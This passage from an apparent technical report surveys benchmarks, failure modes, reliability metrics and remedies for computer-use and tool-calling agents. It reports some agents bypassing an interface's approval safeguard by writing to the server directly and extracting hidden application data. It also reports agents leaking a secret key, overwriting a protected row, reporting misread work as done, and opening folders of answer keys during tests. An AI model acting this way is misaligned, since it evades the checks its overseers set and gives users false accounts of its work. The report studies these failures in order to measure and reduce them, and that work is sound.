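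The table shows results at launch, with a limit of 500 steps per task. A step is one turn in which the model sees the screen and acts. Some runs allowed several calls per step and others only one.

| Model | Calls per step | Strict score | Partial score | Calls per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% | 482 | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% | 597 | $34 |
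| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0% | 49.5% | 150 | $26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% | 191 | $76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318 | $36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One | 8.3% | 41.5% | 253 | $22 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | One | 2.8% | 21.5% | 174 | $4 |

With only 108 tasks, the margin of error on the top strict score is about eight points, so the order of the leading models is uncertain. The gap between the two kinds of score is much larger. Opus 4.8 earned full credit on a fifth of the tasks and, on average, 43% of the credit on the rest. A person would have had to find and finish the missing parts. Each attempt cost $72, so each fully completed task cost about $350. GPT-5.5 completed fewer tasks but used far fewer tokens, so each one it completed cost about $200.

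### What the agents got wrong

The benchmark's researchers read the runs and concluded that the agents could generally click and write code well enough, but failed because they lost track of the task.

| Failure | Example from OSWorld 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Lost constraint | The agent gathers the evidence for the expense claim, then gets the daily allowance wrong |
| Missed update | A chat message overrides a purchasing rule while the agent is reading another request, and the agent keeps to the old rule |
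| Guess instead of a question | The agent submits a visa form without financial evidence that it could have requested from the user |
| Skipped verification | The agent submits the expense claim without noticing wrong fields or missing documents |
| Late click | A pop-up moves after the screenshot, and the agent clicks where its close button used to be |

Missed updates and late clicks are the most distinctive of these failures, but they can't explain most of the low scores. Only ten tasks include a mid-task change, six have a constantly moving screen, and six test whether the agent asks the user. Together these groups cover at most 22 tasks, and the best agent failed to complete about 86. The agents were also weak at three skills that far more tasks require: working out unstated facts (43 tasks), keeping track of many items (43) and reconciling conflicting information (39).

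They also spent under 7% of their effort recovering from errors and repairing them, and about another 10% on verification. The low figure for repair is a problem because the agents made many mistakes, and some noticed a problem but submitted the work anyway.

Some runs did damage that the main score doesn't count. One agent uploaded a project to a code-sharing site along with a secret access key. Another had 398 MB of disk space left and downloaded 372 MB of audio, which filled the disk. Newer models may be more careful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives results from the company's own safety test for computer use, which covers mistakes such as exposing confidential data, sharing a dashboard too widely and deleting data. GPT-6 Astra scored 2.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 9.5% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.0%, where lower is better (OpenAI). No outside group was involved in the test, so OpenAI's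 lead over Claude is less convincing than its improvement on its own older model.

### Clicking, running code or calling the application

An agent with a desktop usually has a terminal too, so it has to choose between tools even when nobody has defined any for the task. To update 40 orders in a spreadsheet, it can click through the cells or write a short script that edits the file. If the orders are in an online system, it may also be able to send requests to the system's API, its interface for other programs.

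Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) offers the cleanest comparison of browser and code tools, because the same models did the same work with both. The firm, which tests AI models, set 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The top models scored two to three points higher with code tools than with the browser, at a half to a third of the cost. With code, an agent can get a cell's exact value from the file instead of reading it off a screenshot.

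Code is less suitable when the visible program enforces rules that the file doesn't. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, GPT-5.5 put 78% of its effort into code, files and APIs, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 put 37% into those and 37% into the screen. In a task about purchase orders, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed a colleague's approval. In another task, GPT-5.5 had to create an animated slide transition but produced a series of rendered frames, which might look right but which the user couldn't edit as a transition.

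Switching back and forth may be worse than sticking with either approach. MiniMax M3 spent 24% of its effort on unproductive changes of course, and 45% of its runs scored zero, compared with 19% for GPT-5.5. But MiniMax M3 is a weaker model, and the comparison rests on one run per task, so it may have switched because it was stuck.

An agent that bypasses the screen can also bypass a safeguard. In 216 runs, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks and extracted hidden data from an application in about 14%. Suppose the shop's refund page requires a manager's approval above $500, but its server accepts any request from a logged-in employee. An agent that writes to the server directly would skip the approval step. The shop can prevent this by enforcing the approval rule on the server, or by giving the agent `issue_refund` with the rule built in and no other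 way to issue refunds. When the agent may freely edit a file, it's better for it to use code by default and then check the result in the program people will use to open the file.

This choice also affects what a benchmark measures. Epoch AI found that about 15% of the original OSWorld's tasks need only a terminal and that agents can largely script another 30%, so a high score partly reflects programming skill.

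### Errors over 318 steps

Long tasks punish small error rates. If an agent gets each step right with probability `p`, if errors are independent, and if it never repairs one, its chance of a perfect run of `n` steps is:

```
P(success) = p^n

0.99^318  ≈ 0.04
0.999^318 ≈ 0.73
```

If an agent completed each step correctly 99% of the time, it would finish about 4% of 318-step tasks. At 99.9%, it would finish about 73%. The same improvement would make less difference in ten-step tasks, raising the completion rate from about 90% to 99%.

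Real agents break all the assumptions behind this calculation. They can correct some of their errors. An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps but fixes nine in ten of them has an effective error rate of 0.1%, which raises its success rate from 4% to 73% even if it clicks no more accurately. Mistakes on many steps also don't matter much, because an agent that scrolls too far can scroll back.

Errors also aren't independent. If the agent misreads the expense policy at the start, it may fill in 20 fields wrongly for the same reason. For a given average error rate, this clustering leaves more runs with no errors. It also means that a mistake in the first few minutes can guarantee that a run fails, even if few steps remain.

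The results from OSWorld 2.0 show how far off the formula can be. Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of tasks using 318 calls per task, which would imply a 99.4% success rate per call. When it could make several calls per step, it used 597 per task. At the same success rate per call, it should have completed about 2.5% of tasks. It completed 18.2%, so the 279 extra calls evidently didn't each add another chance of failure.

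Agents still did worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, and no model in that comparison completed any that take more than 163 minutes. But 44% of the tasks that people can do in under half an hour were also hard for agents, meaning that the average partial score was below 30%. For example, an agent that sees one still image every few seconds may repeatedly miss a moving pop-up that a person closes without thinking.

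### Scores since June

Newer models score much higher, but it is easy to exaggerate the gain. By early September, nobody had updated the benchmark's official leaderboard since 25 June, according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026). Most later figures come from the companies that make the models, and they differ in tasks, grading and type of score. Steel.dev, a site that tracks published results, notes these differences for version 2.0. The version 2.1 figures are from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. A dash means the source gives no strict score.

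| Model | Version and conditions | Partial score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.0, run by the benchmark's authors | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0, run by Snorkel AI, a co-author | 62.7% | 27.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0, run by Snorkel AI | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.0, August release, offline tasks only | 72.6% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.0, August release, with tasks and grading modified by Anthropic | 77.9% | 41.7% |
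| GPT-6 Astra | 2.1, offline tasks only | 79.5% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.1, offline tasks only | 83.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1, offline tasks only | 87.2% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.1, offline tasks only | 89.3% | – |

The offline tasks work without internet access. GPT-6 Astra appears twice, with scores seven points apart, and the difference must come from the version or the test conditions because the model is the same. The difference between 54.8% for Opus 4.8 and 89.3% for Fable 5.2 therefore isn't evidence of a 34-point gain. Fable 5.2's 5.8-point lead over Fable 5.1 is a fairer measure of recent progress because both scores are from version 2.1.

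Comparing 89.3% with 20.6% would be a worse mistake, because the first is a partial score and the second is a strict one. A partial score doesn't determine the strict score. In Fable 5.1's run on version 2.0, the tasks it didn't complete earned an average of 62% of the credit. If the same were true of Fable 5.2 on version 2.1, it would complete about 72% of the tasks. If its incomplete tasks earned 80%, it would complete fewer than half. That difference would matter to a shop because it determines how many jobs a person has to reopen.

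OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists computer use among the improvements in the company's newest models. The most relevant figure comes from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, where GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points and cost less than a third as much to run, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Only 34% of the benchmark's public tasks rely mainly on graphical software, so the gain could have come from better coding or research.

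Agents have also become faster and cheaper. In OpenAI's simulation of response times, GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol took 75. Simular, another company that helped create the benchmark, reports a strict score of 28.25% at $15.70 per task. That is about $56 per completed task, less than a sixth of what Opus 4.8 cost in June.

### Is computer use solved?

Artificial Analysis argues that one part of computer use, operating a browser, is solved. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98% on its 52 office tasks, using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. Several leading models lost no points to faulty browser actions. The firm looked for fair ways to make the tasks harder, but found none that still separated the top models by browser skill. It published its findings instead of launching the benchmark.

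*OSWORLD 2.0* concludes that agents are "still far from professional-level computer use". It tested models from the first half of 2026, and later models have made that conclusion partly outdated. Fable 5.1's strict score of 41.7% is so far above 20.6% that the modified grading alone probably doesn't explain the difference. But the agent still left something wrong or missing in more than half of the tasks.

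The two results are compatible, because an office task with clear instructions tests whether an agent can operate the program, while a long workflow also tests whether it can work out what the user needs and keep to it as things change. There is strong evidence that the best models have nearly reached the ceiling in operating programs, at least in familiar software. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) scored over 2,800 intermediate goals in OSWorld-style tasks and still found click mistakes. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% by that method, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld itself. But the study covers a range of models and predates the newest ones.

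OpenAI treats the second ability as an open problem. In *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (October 2026), the company describes its next goal as agents that can use specialised software to solve complex business problems. It is exploring how to train models to understand a company's rules, carry out workflows with many steps and check the work against the original request. OSWorld 2.0 exposed weaknesses in similar areas in June.

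Verification is also the weak point in the easier office tasks. The top models lost few points, mostly by misreading values on the screen, but they usually reported the work as done anyway. In the shop, an agent could read $64 as $46, make every click in the refund form correctly, and tell the customer that the refund is done.

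## How is the reliability of an agent loop measured?

A test of a shop's refund agent can score a single tool call, the whole trajectory, the final state of the shop's database or the agent's report to the customer. Whether the test catches an error, such as a refund of $46 instead of $64, depends on which of these it scores. These checks can disagree about the same run. Suppose the agent looks up order 8841, skips `check_policy`, correctly refunds $64, and promises the money by Friday although no tool returned a date. The final state of the database is correct, but the trajectory is missing a step and the report includes an unsupported promise.

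| What the test scores | Result for this run | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The refund call | Pass: right tool, order and amount | Everything before and after the call |
| The trajectory | Fail: no policy check | False statements, if it compares only the calls |
| The final state | Pass: one refund of $64 | Skipped checks, leaked data, false statements |
| The report | Fail: invented date | Any error the agent doesn't mention |

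BFCL checks calls by matching their syntax, while OSWorld 2.0's checkpoints mostly score the final state. A shop that checked only the final state of its database would keep using this agent until the agent skipped the policy check on an order that didn't qualify.

An agent's final answer is the easiest part of a run to read, but it can reveal very little about what the agent did. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), researchers took correct runs by agents that work with medical records and planted one error in each. If the final answer mentioned the altered value, they changed it there too. In 18 runs, they made a potassium or magnesium dose ten times too large or too small. The final answer never mentioned the dose, so it stayed the same in all 18. Substituting another patient's record number left the answer unchanged in half of 60 runs.

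Trajectory checks, by contrast, can fail an agent for taking a sensible route that isn't in the reference. Some departures from the reference also matter much more than others. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that each additional deviation in a commit action cut the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks. A 92% cut in the odds would lower an agent's chance of success from 80% to about 24%. Part of this effect is built in, because the benchmark grades the database, which only commit actions change.

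### One success or eight in a row

A single run also can't show whether the agent would succeed again. Researchers therefore run each task `n` times, count the successes `c`, and calculate one or more of these measures:

```
pass@1 = c / n
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
```

`C(a, b)` is the number of ways to choose `b` items from `a`. Pass@k estimates the chance that at least one of `k` attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k estimates the chance that all `k` succeed. Both require at least `k` runs of each task, and researchers average the results over all tasks.

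If the refund agent succeeds in six of eight runs, its pass@1 is 0.75. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight runs, and 15 of them contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or 0.21. Pass@4 is 1 because only two runs failed, so any four include a success. Raising 0.75 to the fourth power gives 0.32 instead of 0.21, and this method tends to overstate pass^k when there are few runs.

Pass@k suits work where somebody can try several answers and keep the best one, such as code with a good set of tests. It is a poor measure for agents that issue refunds, because a shop can't issue several refunds and keep only the correct one.

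Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly on pass^k. For example, one agent might always succeed on 80% of tasks and always fail on the rest, while another has an 80% chance of success on every task.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fails on the same tasks every time | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B: can fail on any task | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

Agent A is easier to manage. Once the shop knows which requests Agent A can't handle, staff can take those over, while Agent B's mistakes could happen on any request.

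Pass^k measures whether an agent repeats its success on the same task, so pass^8 isn't the chance that eight different customers all get the right refund. If their requests are a random sample of the tasks, that chance is 0.8 to the eighth power, or 17%, for both agents.

### τ-bench and its successors

The measure became popular through τ-bench, which Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, launched in June 2024. A task works like this:

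1. A language model plays the customer. Its instructions, which the agent can't see, might tell it to ask for a flight to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles and, if that is impossible, to cancel and rebook.
2. The agent receives the company's policy and a set of tools. The policy might say that customers can't change basic economy tickets.
3. The two exchange messages, and the agent calls tools that read or change a simulated database.
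4. Software compares the final database with the expected one. As *Counsel* (2026) describes, it also checks whether the agent told the customer any required information, such as a price.

In the original τ-bench, only the agent has tools. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added telecom tasks in which the customer also has tools, so the agent has to guide the customer's actions. The simulated customer is also more dependable, because its tools and what it can observe constrain what it does.

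Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, from March 2026, added voice calls and a bank with 698 internal documents. GPT-5.2 completed about 25% of the banking tasks, and only 40% when it received exactly the documents it needed. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, September 2026) tests how well a coding agent builds a service agent. The coding agent gets a company's records, an existing codebase and a client to question, and its score depends on how well the service agent handles new simulated customers. The models asked the client almost no questions and tended to deliver their first design that ran.

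### Faults in the answer key

An agent that does nothing can pass the database check when the right response is to decline a request, because the database shouldn't change. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that such an agent scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% on its retail tasks. Its pass^k scores are the same for any `k`, because it does nothing every time. If `k` is five or more, it would outscore an agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every airline task.

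Cuadron and colleagues also found faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. According to *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a page by researchers at Princeton University, some answer keys contained the wrong passenger details or required the agent to cancel flights that the policy said it couldn't cancel. Other tasks were ambiguous or involved dates that had already passed. The Princeton team removed all 24 tasks and published results with and without them. The table draws on that page, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, and the pages for GPT-5.2 at its extra-high reasoning setting.

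| Measure | All 50 tasks | 26 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 51.6% | 67.7% |
| Calibration, GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Highest accuracy among 13 agents | 58.8% | 83.1% |
| Lowest accuracy among 13 agents | 21.3% | 32.1% |

Calibration improved because a wrong answer key makes an agent look overconfident when its confidence is justified. GPT-5.2's two accuracy scores imply that it passed only about 34% of the faulty tasks. Some of those tasks may also have been harder, so the 16-point gain doesn't measure the effect of the faults alone. But the model was the same in both columns, which supports Albayaydh and colleagues' argument that researchers need to separate real progress from corrections of earlier measurement errors. The cleaning targeted wrong answers and unclear tasks, so an agent that does nothing may still pass some of the 26 tasks.

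A task can also have more than one right answer. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) reports seven such tasks among the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench. The airline policy allows compensation "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" a reservation. In one task, three models interpreted this to mean that the customer must first change or cancel, and withheld the compensation. The answer key was based on the more generous reading, so all 12 runs failed.

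GPT-5 passed 32.1% of its runs on these seven tasks and 64.5% on the others. Removing the seven tasks widened its lead over Kimi-K2-Thinking from 12.5 to 16.2 points. Because GPT-5, the strongest model, dropped so much on these tasks, Cao infers that ambiguity rather than difficulty lowered the scores, but seven tasks are too few to settle this. Cao also found that two rules in the retail tasks were unclear but did not affect any scores, because the tools rejected the disputed actions.

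Sierra changed 29 of the airline tasks in τ³-bench, including all seven that Cao identified, but did not change the policy. Two of the changed tasks depend on whether a customer may upgrade a basic economy ticket to change the flight. The revised answers allow this in one task and forbid it in the other. One more sentence in the policy would have settled both tasks and any future task that raises the same question.

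### Princeton's four dimensions

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that a success rate leaves out most of what engineers mean by reliability. They take four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and measure them with 12 scores, each from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Question | How they compute it |
|---|---|---|
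| Consistency | Does the agent get the same outcome each time? | `(2p − 1)²` for each task, where `p` is the share of runs that succeed |
| | Does it take the same actions? | 1 minus the average difference between pairs of runs, once for the mix of actions and once for their order |
| | Does it use similar resources? | `exp(−CV)`, where `CV` is the standard deviation of cost, time or calls divided by the mean, averaged over these resources |
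| Robustness | Does it cope with tool faults, changed data formats and reworded requests? | Accuracy under each change divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Does stated confidence match the success rate? | 1 minus the average gap between them, after grouping runs by confidence |
| | Is confidence higher for successes than for failures? | AUROC |
| | How good is the confidence overall? | 1 minus the average of `(confidence − outcome)²`, known as the Brier score |
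| Safety | How often does the agent break a rule, and how badly? | 1 minus the share of runs with a violation times its average severity |

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier-based measure of predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide rare but severe harm.

An agent that succeeds in four of five runs has an outcome consistency of 0.36 on that task. An agent that succeeds every time or fails every time scores 1. The formula in the preprint mistakenly gave every task with mixed results a score of zero. The team has since corrected it, so earlier consistency figures are not comparable with the current ones.

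Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on the clean τ-bench tasks and on GAIA, which has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing and files. They repeated tasks, had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each, and made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%. After each run, they asked the agent how confident it was.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports accuracy ranging from 16.7% to 80.0% across τ-bench and GAIA, but overall reliability ranging only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The tracker's pages for *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* show where the τ-bench gains came from.

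| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

GPT-5.5 succeeds almost four times as often as Claude 3 Haiku but has only slightly higher outcome consistency, partly because Haiku fails some tasks every time, which counts as consistent. The published figures fit three runs per task, with Haiku getting the same outcome every time on 19 of the 26 tasks, GPT-5.2 on 20 and GPT-5.5 on 21.

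Over four-fifths of the overall gain from Haiku to GPT-5.5 comes from predictability, a score that depends partly on accuracy. An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a Brier-based score equal to its accuracy, so it would appear more predictable whenever it got better at the tasks.

The conclusion that reliability lags behind accuracy is therefore harder to interpret than the two ranges suggest. A weak agent can score well on consistency and robustness, which leaves less room for improvement, and a point of accuracy isn't equivalent to a point of reliability. The separate scores are more useful. Eight of the 15 models lost no accuracy to tool faults, but every model lost some to rewording, and the worst lost about a quarter. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common safety violations on τ-bench in all the models.

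### ReliabilityBench and injected faults

Gupta's *ReliabilityBench* (2025) combines repeated runs, rewording and tool faults. It calculates pass^k at each level of rewording and faults, so a developer can see whether an agent that handles each problem separately can also handle both together.

The harness injects a fault by intercepting a tool call and, with a set probability, returning something other than the normal result. The shop could make `look_up_order` report a timeout, refuse a call after too many requests, leave out part of an order, or rename the `amount` field to `total`. The harness then checks whether the agent still reaches the right final state.

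Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, with two runs per condition. Each model ran in both ReAct, a harness that alternates between reasoning and action, and Reflexion, a harness that also has the model review its failures.

The paper's introduction states that single-run scores overestimate reliability by 20–40%, but its results, from two old models, show smaller overestimates. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1% with the strongest rewording tested. With rewording and faults together, both runs succeeded in 84.0% of cases, so the 96.9% measured without either was about 15% too high. On travel tasks without faults, ReAct succeeded in 87.5% of single runs but in both runs only 75% of the time, so the single-run score was about 17% too high.

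Refusals for making too many calls appeared to reduce success the most, with a success rate of 93.75%, compared with 98.75% for timeouts. However, each condition had 80 runs, so the difference is only four runs. The two harnesses differed more clearly, with ReAct recovering from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52.

ReliabilityBench also leaves out the most dangerous fault for a shop, a refund that goes through before the call times out. When it injects a timeout, it returns the error without running the tool, so retrying is always safe.

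### Other threats to validity

The harness can affect a score as much as the model does, so a score describes a model in a particular harness. Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard ranks each combination of harness and model separately. It lists o4-mini High at 56% in one entry and 18% in another, and GPT-5 Medium at 48% and 30%. Each entry rests on one run of 50 tasks, but the o4-mini gap is far too large to plausibly be due to chance.

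An agent's score also depends on how the customer is simulated. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) used Llama-3.1-8B to play the customer in τ-bench's retail tasks. A small model may forget a detail from its instructions or agree to something the customer was supposed to refuse. The agent then fails because of the simulator's mistake, and its score isn't comparable with one from a test with a better simulator. Customers who are too cooperative inflate the score. In Sierra's voice tests, agents completed 31–51% of tasks with clean audio and customers who didn't interrupt, but 26–38% with realistic noise and interruptions.

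When a language model grades the runs, its mistakes affect the score. Princeton's safety results depend on such a judge. One way to test a judge is to plant known errors in correct runs, as the clinical study did. The study also included 60 harmless edits, such as adding a zero to the end of a decimal, because a judge that flags every change would catch all the planted errors without distinguishing them from harmless edits.

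Contamination occurs when an agent has access to the answers. Princeton removed one harness from its τ-bench leaderboard in December 2025 because the examples it showed the model included tasks from the test. A later audit of the team's GAIA harness found that agents could open a folder containing the correct answers. Agents also often went straight to websites that host the answers. Blocking those sites fixes this leak, but it can't remove answers that a model saw during training.

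Resource limits can cause an agent to fail a task it would have completed with more time. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, which found that 28 tasks, about a third of the benchmark, needed repair. In 29% of these, the problem involved limits on time, memory or processing power, which the task creators had set based on their own use. Another 43% depended on software packages or websites that had since changed, so an agent could fail a task it would have passed months earlier. Some tasks had several faults. The most common fault was a check that enforced a requirement missing from the instructions.

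### How much 50 tasks can show

Even a perfect benchmark leaves a wide margin of error if it is small. Suppose the refund agent completes 40 of 50 tasks in one run each. The Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, gives this 95% confidence interval:

```
interval = (p + z²/2n ± z × sqrt(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

p = 0.80, n = 50, z = 1.96   →   67% to 89%
```

The shop can't tell from this test whether the agent fails one request in three or one in nine. With 160 successes in 200 tasks, the interval would narrow to 74–85%. Princeton's clean subset has only 26 tasks, so a score of 21 has an interval of 62–91%.

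Running each of 50 tasks five times shows how stable the agent is on those tasks, but provides little evidence about requests the test doesn't cover, so the 250 runs don't count as 250 independent tasks. To allow for this, researchers can repeatedly draw 50 tasks at random from their set, with replacement, keeping all the runs of each task together, and see how much the average varies. If they are comparing two agents, they should give both the same tasks and analyse the differences task by task, which removes much of the noise caused by varying task difficulty.

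Measuring rare errors requires even larger samples. If the agent makes no wrong payments on 50 independent requests, its true rate of wrong payments could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 requests without an error.

### A minimal evaluation design

A shop can learn more from a small test if it scores tool selection, stopping and completion separately. In a full run, one early mistake can spoil every later step, so the tests of selection and stopping start from recorded runs cut off at a chosen point.

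| Part | Starting point | The agent passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | A recorded run, cut off just before a decision | Its next step is on a list of acceptable ones, which may include a question or no call at all |
| Stopping | Recorded runs in which the work is finished, one refund remains, or only the customer can supply a missing fact | It continues when a refund remains and returns control in the other two cases |
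| Completion | A fresh database and a new conversation | The database ends in an acceptable state, required checks came before any payment, and the report matches what happened |

The shop could reasonably start with fifty requests from past conversations. Some should come in pairs that differ in one detail, so that the shop can calculate paired accuracy. At least two people should agree on the acceptable outcomes before the test. If the policy can be read two ways, they should clarify it or accept both readings.

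For the completion part, the shop runs each request eight times, for a total of 400 runs. It resets the database each time and keeps the model version, tool definitions, simulated customer, and time and turn limits fixed. It then reports pass@1 with its confidence interval, pass^8, the number of wrong payments, and the number of runs that ended at a limit. Further runs add two faults: a lookup that times out and a refund that goes through without a confirmation. The agent passes the refund fault only if the customer receives exactly one refund.

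Before testing the real agent, the shop should test one that does nothing and one that refunds every order. If either scores well overall, the tasks or the checks need repair. Someone should also read every failed run and a sample of the successful ones, since a faulty check can wrongly pass or fail a run.

The three scores help locate a fault. An agent that picks the right next step but keeps working after the last refund has a stopping problem, which clearer tool descriptions probably won't solve. If an agent does well on both recorded parts but fails full runs, the cause may be the simulated customer, a harness that loses a result, or an error that builds up over the conversation.

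## Which remedies reduce these errors, and what do they cost?

Developers can address an agent's errors during training, when the model decides whether to call a tool, while it writes the call, and before the harness runs it. Many remedies reduce one kind of error but increase another. For example, a remedy that prevents needless calls may also make the agent skip necessary ones, so any test of a remedy has to count both kinds of error.

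### Masking invalid tokens

Schema-constrained generation prevents the model from writing a call that breaks the tool's schema. Before each token, software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid call and sets the probability of all others to zero. The model then chooses among the rest. For the refund tool, the mask works like this:

| Text so far | What the mask allows next |
|---|---|
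| `{"name": "` | The beginning of `look_up_order`, `check_policy` or `issue_refund` |
| `{"amount": ` | The beginning of a number |
| `{"amount": 46` | More of the number or a comma, but no closing bracket, because `order_id` is still missing |

With the mask, the model can no longer invent a tool or omit a required argument, but it can still refund $46 instead of $64, since both are numbers. The mask can also do harm if the customer never gave an order number, because a model that has started the call must write something in that field to finish it.

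Masking helps models that often get the format wrong. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's tool selection on one benchmark from 49.5% to 78.1%. But the Llama and Mistral models in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) already wrote valid calls, and masking changed their accuracy on BFCL by 0.0 points. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) gives examples of errors that remain, in which a call fits the schema but fails BFCL's check because an argument has the wrong value.

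The main risk is more over-calling. A mask that allows only tool names removes the option of calling nothing, and *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) warns that such a system will confidently send a legal question to a weather service. Adding a "none" option may not be enough. The list in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* had one, yet Qwen2.5-3B's score on a reliability test fell from 83.6% to 60.9%, probably because the list still made the model more likely to name a tool. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes how, in small models, a constraint can turn a visible format failure into a valid but wrong decision. In the shop, a garbled refund call that would have produced an error could become a well-formed call that pays out the wrong amount.

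A mask also enforces only the constraints in the schema. According to *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026), the description of one Google Calendar argument gives a maximum of 250 that is missing from the schema. The shop could add a maximum refund to its schema, but the harness has to look in the database to check that order 8841 cost $64.

### Correcting only the risky decisions

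Developers often try to reduce needless tool calls by rewording the system prompt or having the model reason first. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (Ke, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on Qwen3-4B. The table shows how often the model called a tool when none fitted, and how often it skipped one it needed.

| System prompt | Over-calls, no reasoning | Over-calls, with reasoning | Skips, no reasoning | Skips, with reasoning |
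|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short caution | 34.4% | 1.9% | 2.8% | 15.7% |
| Neutral | 29.7% | 0.7% | 17.3% | 19.1% |
| Emphatic ban on needless calls | 26.0% | 0.4% | 13.8% | 20.2% |

Reasoning almost eliminated over-calls but increased skips under all three prompts. No wording minimised both errors.

Ke and colleagues' alternative, PRISMS, changes the model's behaviour only when a mistake seems likely. Like the steering with tool vectors, it adds a direction to the model's internal state, but this direction affects whether the model calls a tool at all. It uses neurons, small units within each layer that each add a fixed pattern to the hidden state, at a strength that depends on the input. The method has four steps:

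1. Run the model eight times on each training request, and keep the requests that it always handles correctly or always gets wrong.
2. Find the neurons that contribute most to the hidden state in each group.
3. Train one probe on these neurons to predict over-calls and another to predict skips.
4. On a new request, read both probes before the model writes anything. If the predicted risk of an over-call is above 0.7, push the model away from calling. Otherwise, if the risk of a skip is above 0.7, push it towards calling. If both risks are low, change nothing.

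The next table compares selective pushes with pushes on every request, again in Qwen3-4B. The counts follow from the published rates.

| Intervention | Over-calls on 177 requests where no tool fits | Correct calls on 45 requests that need one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 34 |
| Push every request away from calling | 1 | 23 |
| Push every request towards calling | 102 | 41 |
| Push only when a probe predicts an error | 6 | 41 |

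Selective pushes cut over-calls from 13.1% to 2.6% and raised correct calls from 68.9% to 83.1% across six models with up to 14 billion parameters. Half of the gain in correct calls comes from Gemma 3 4B, whose rate rose from 7.8% to 50.8%.

A simpler method would achieve some of the improvement. Of Qwen3-4B's 48 over-calls, 47 occurred when the model had no tools, and any harness would reject those because it has nothing to run. Llama 3.1 8B provides better evidence of improvement. Its calls to an unsuitable tool fell from 22.8% to 9.6%, and its correct calls rose from 68.5% to 75.1%.

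The probes predicted over-calls and skips with an AUROC of about 0.9 or higher, but that test excluded requests the model got right only some of the time, which are presumably the hardest to predict. A third probe detected wrong arguments with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90, but only after the model had written the call. Shifting the model's hidden state didn't correct them. A harness could block the call or have the model write another, but Ke and colleagues didn't test this.

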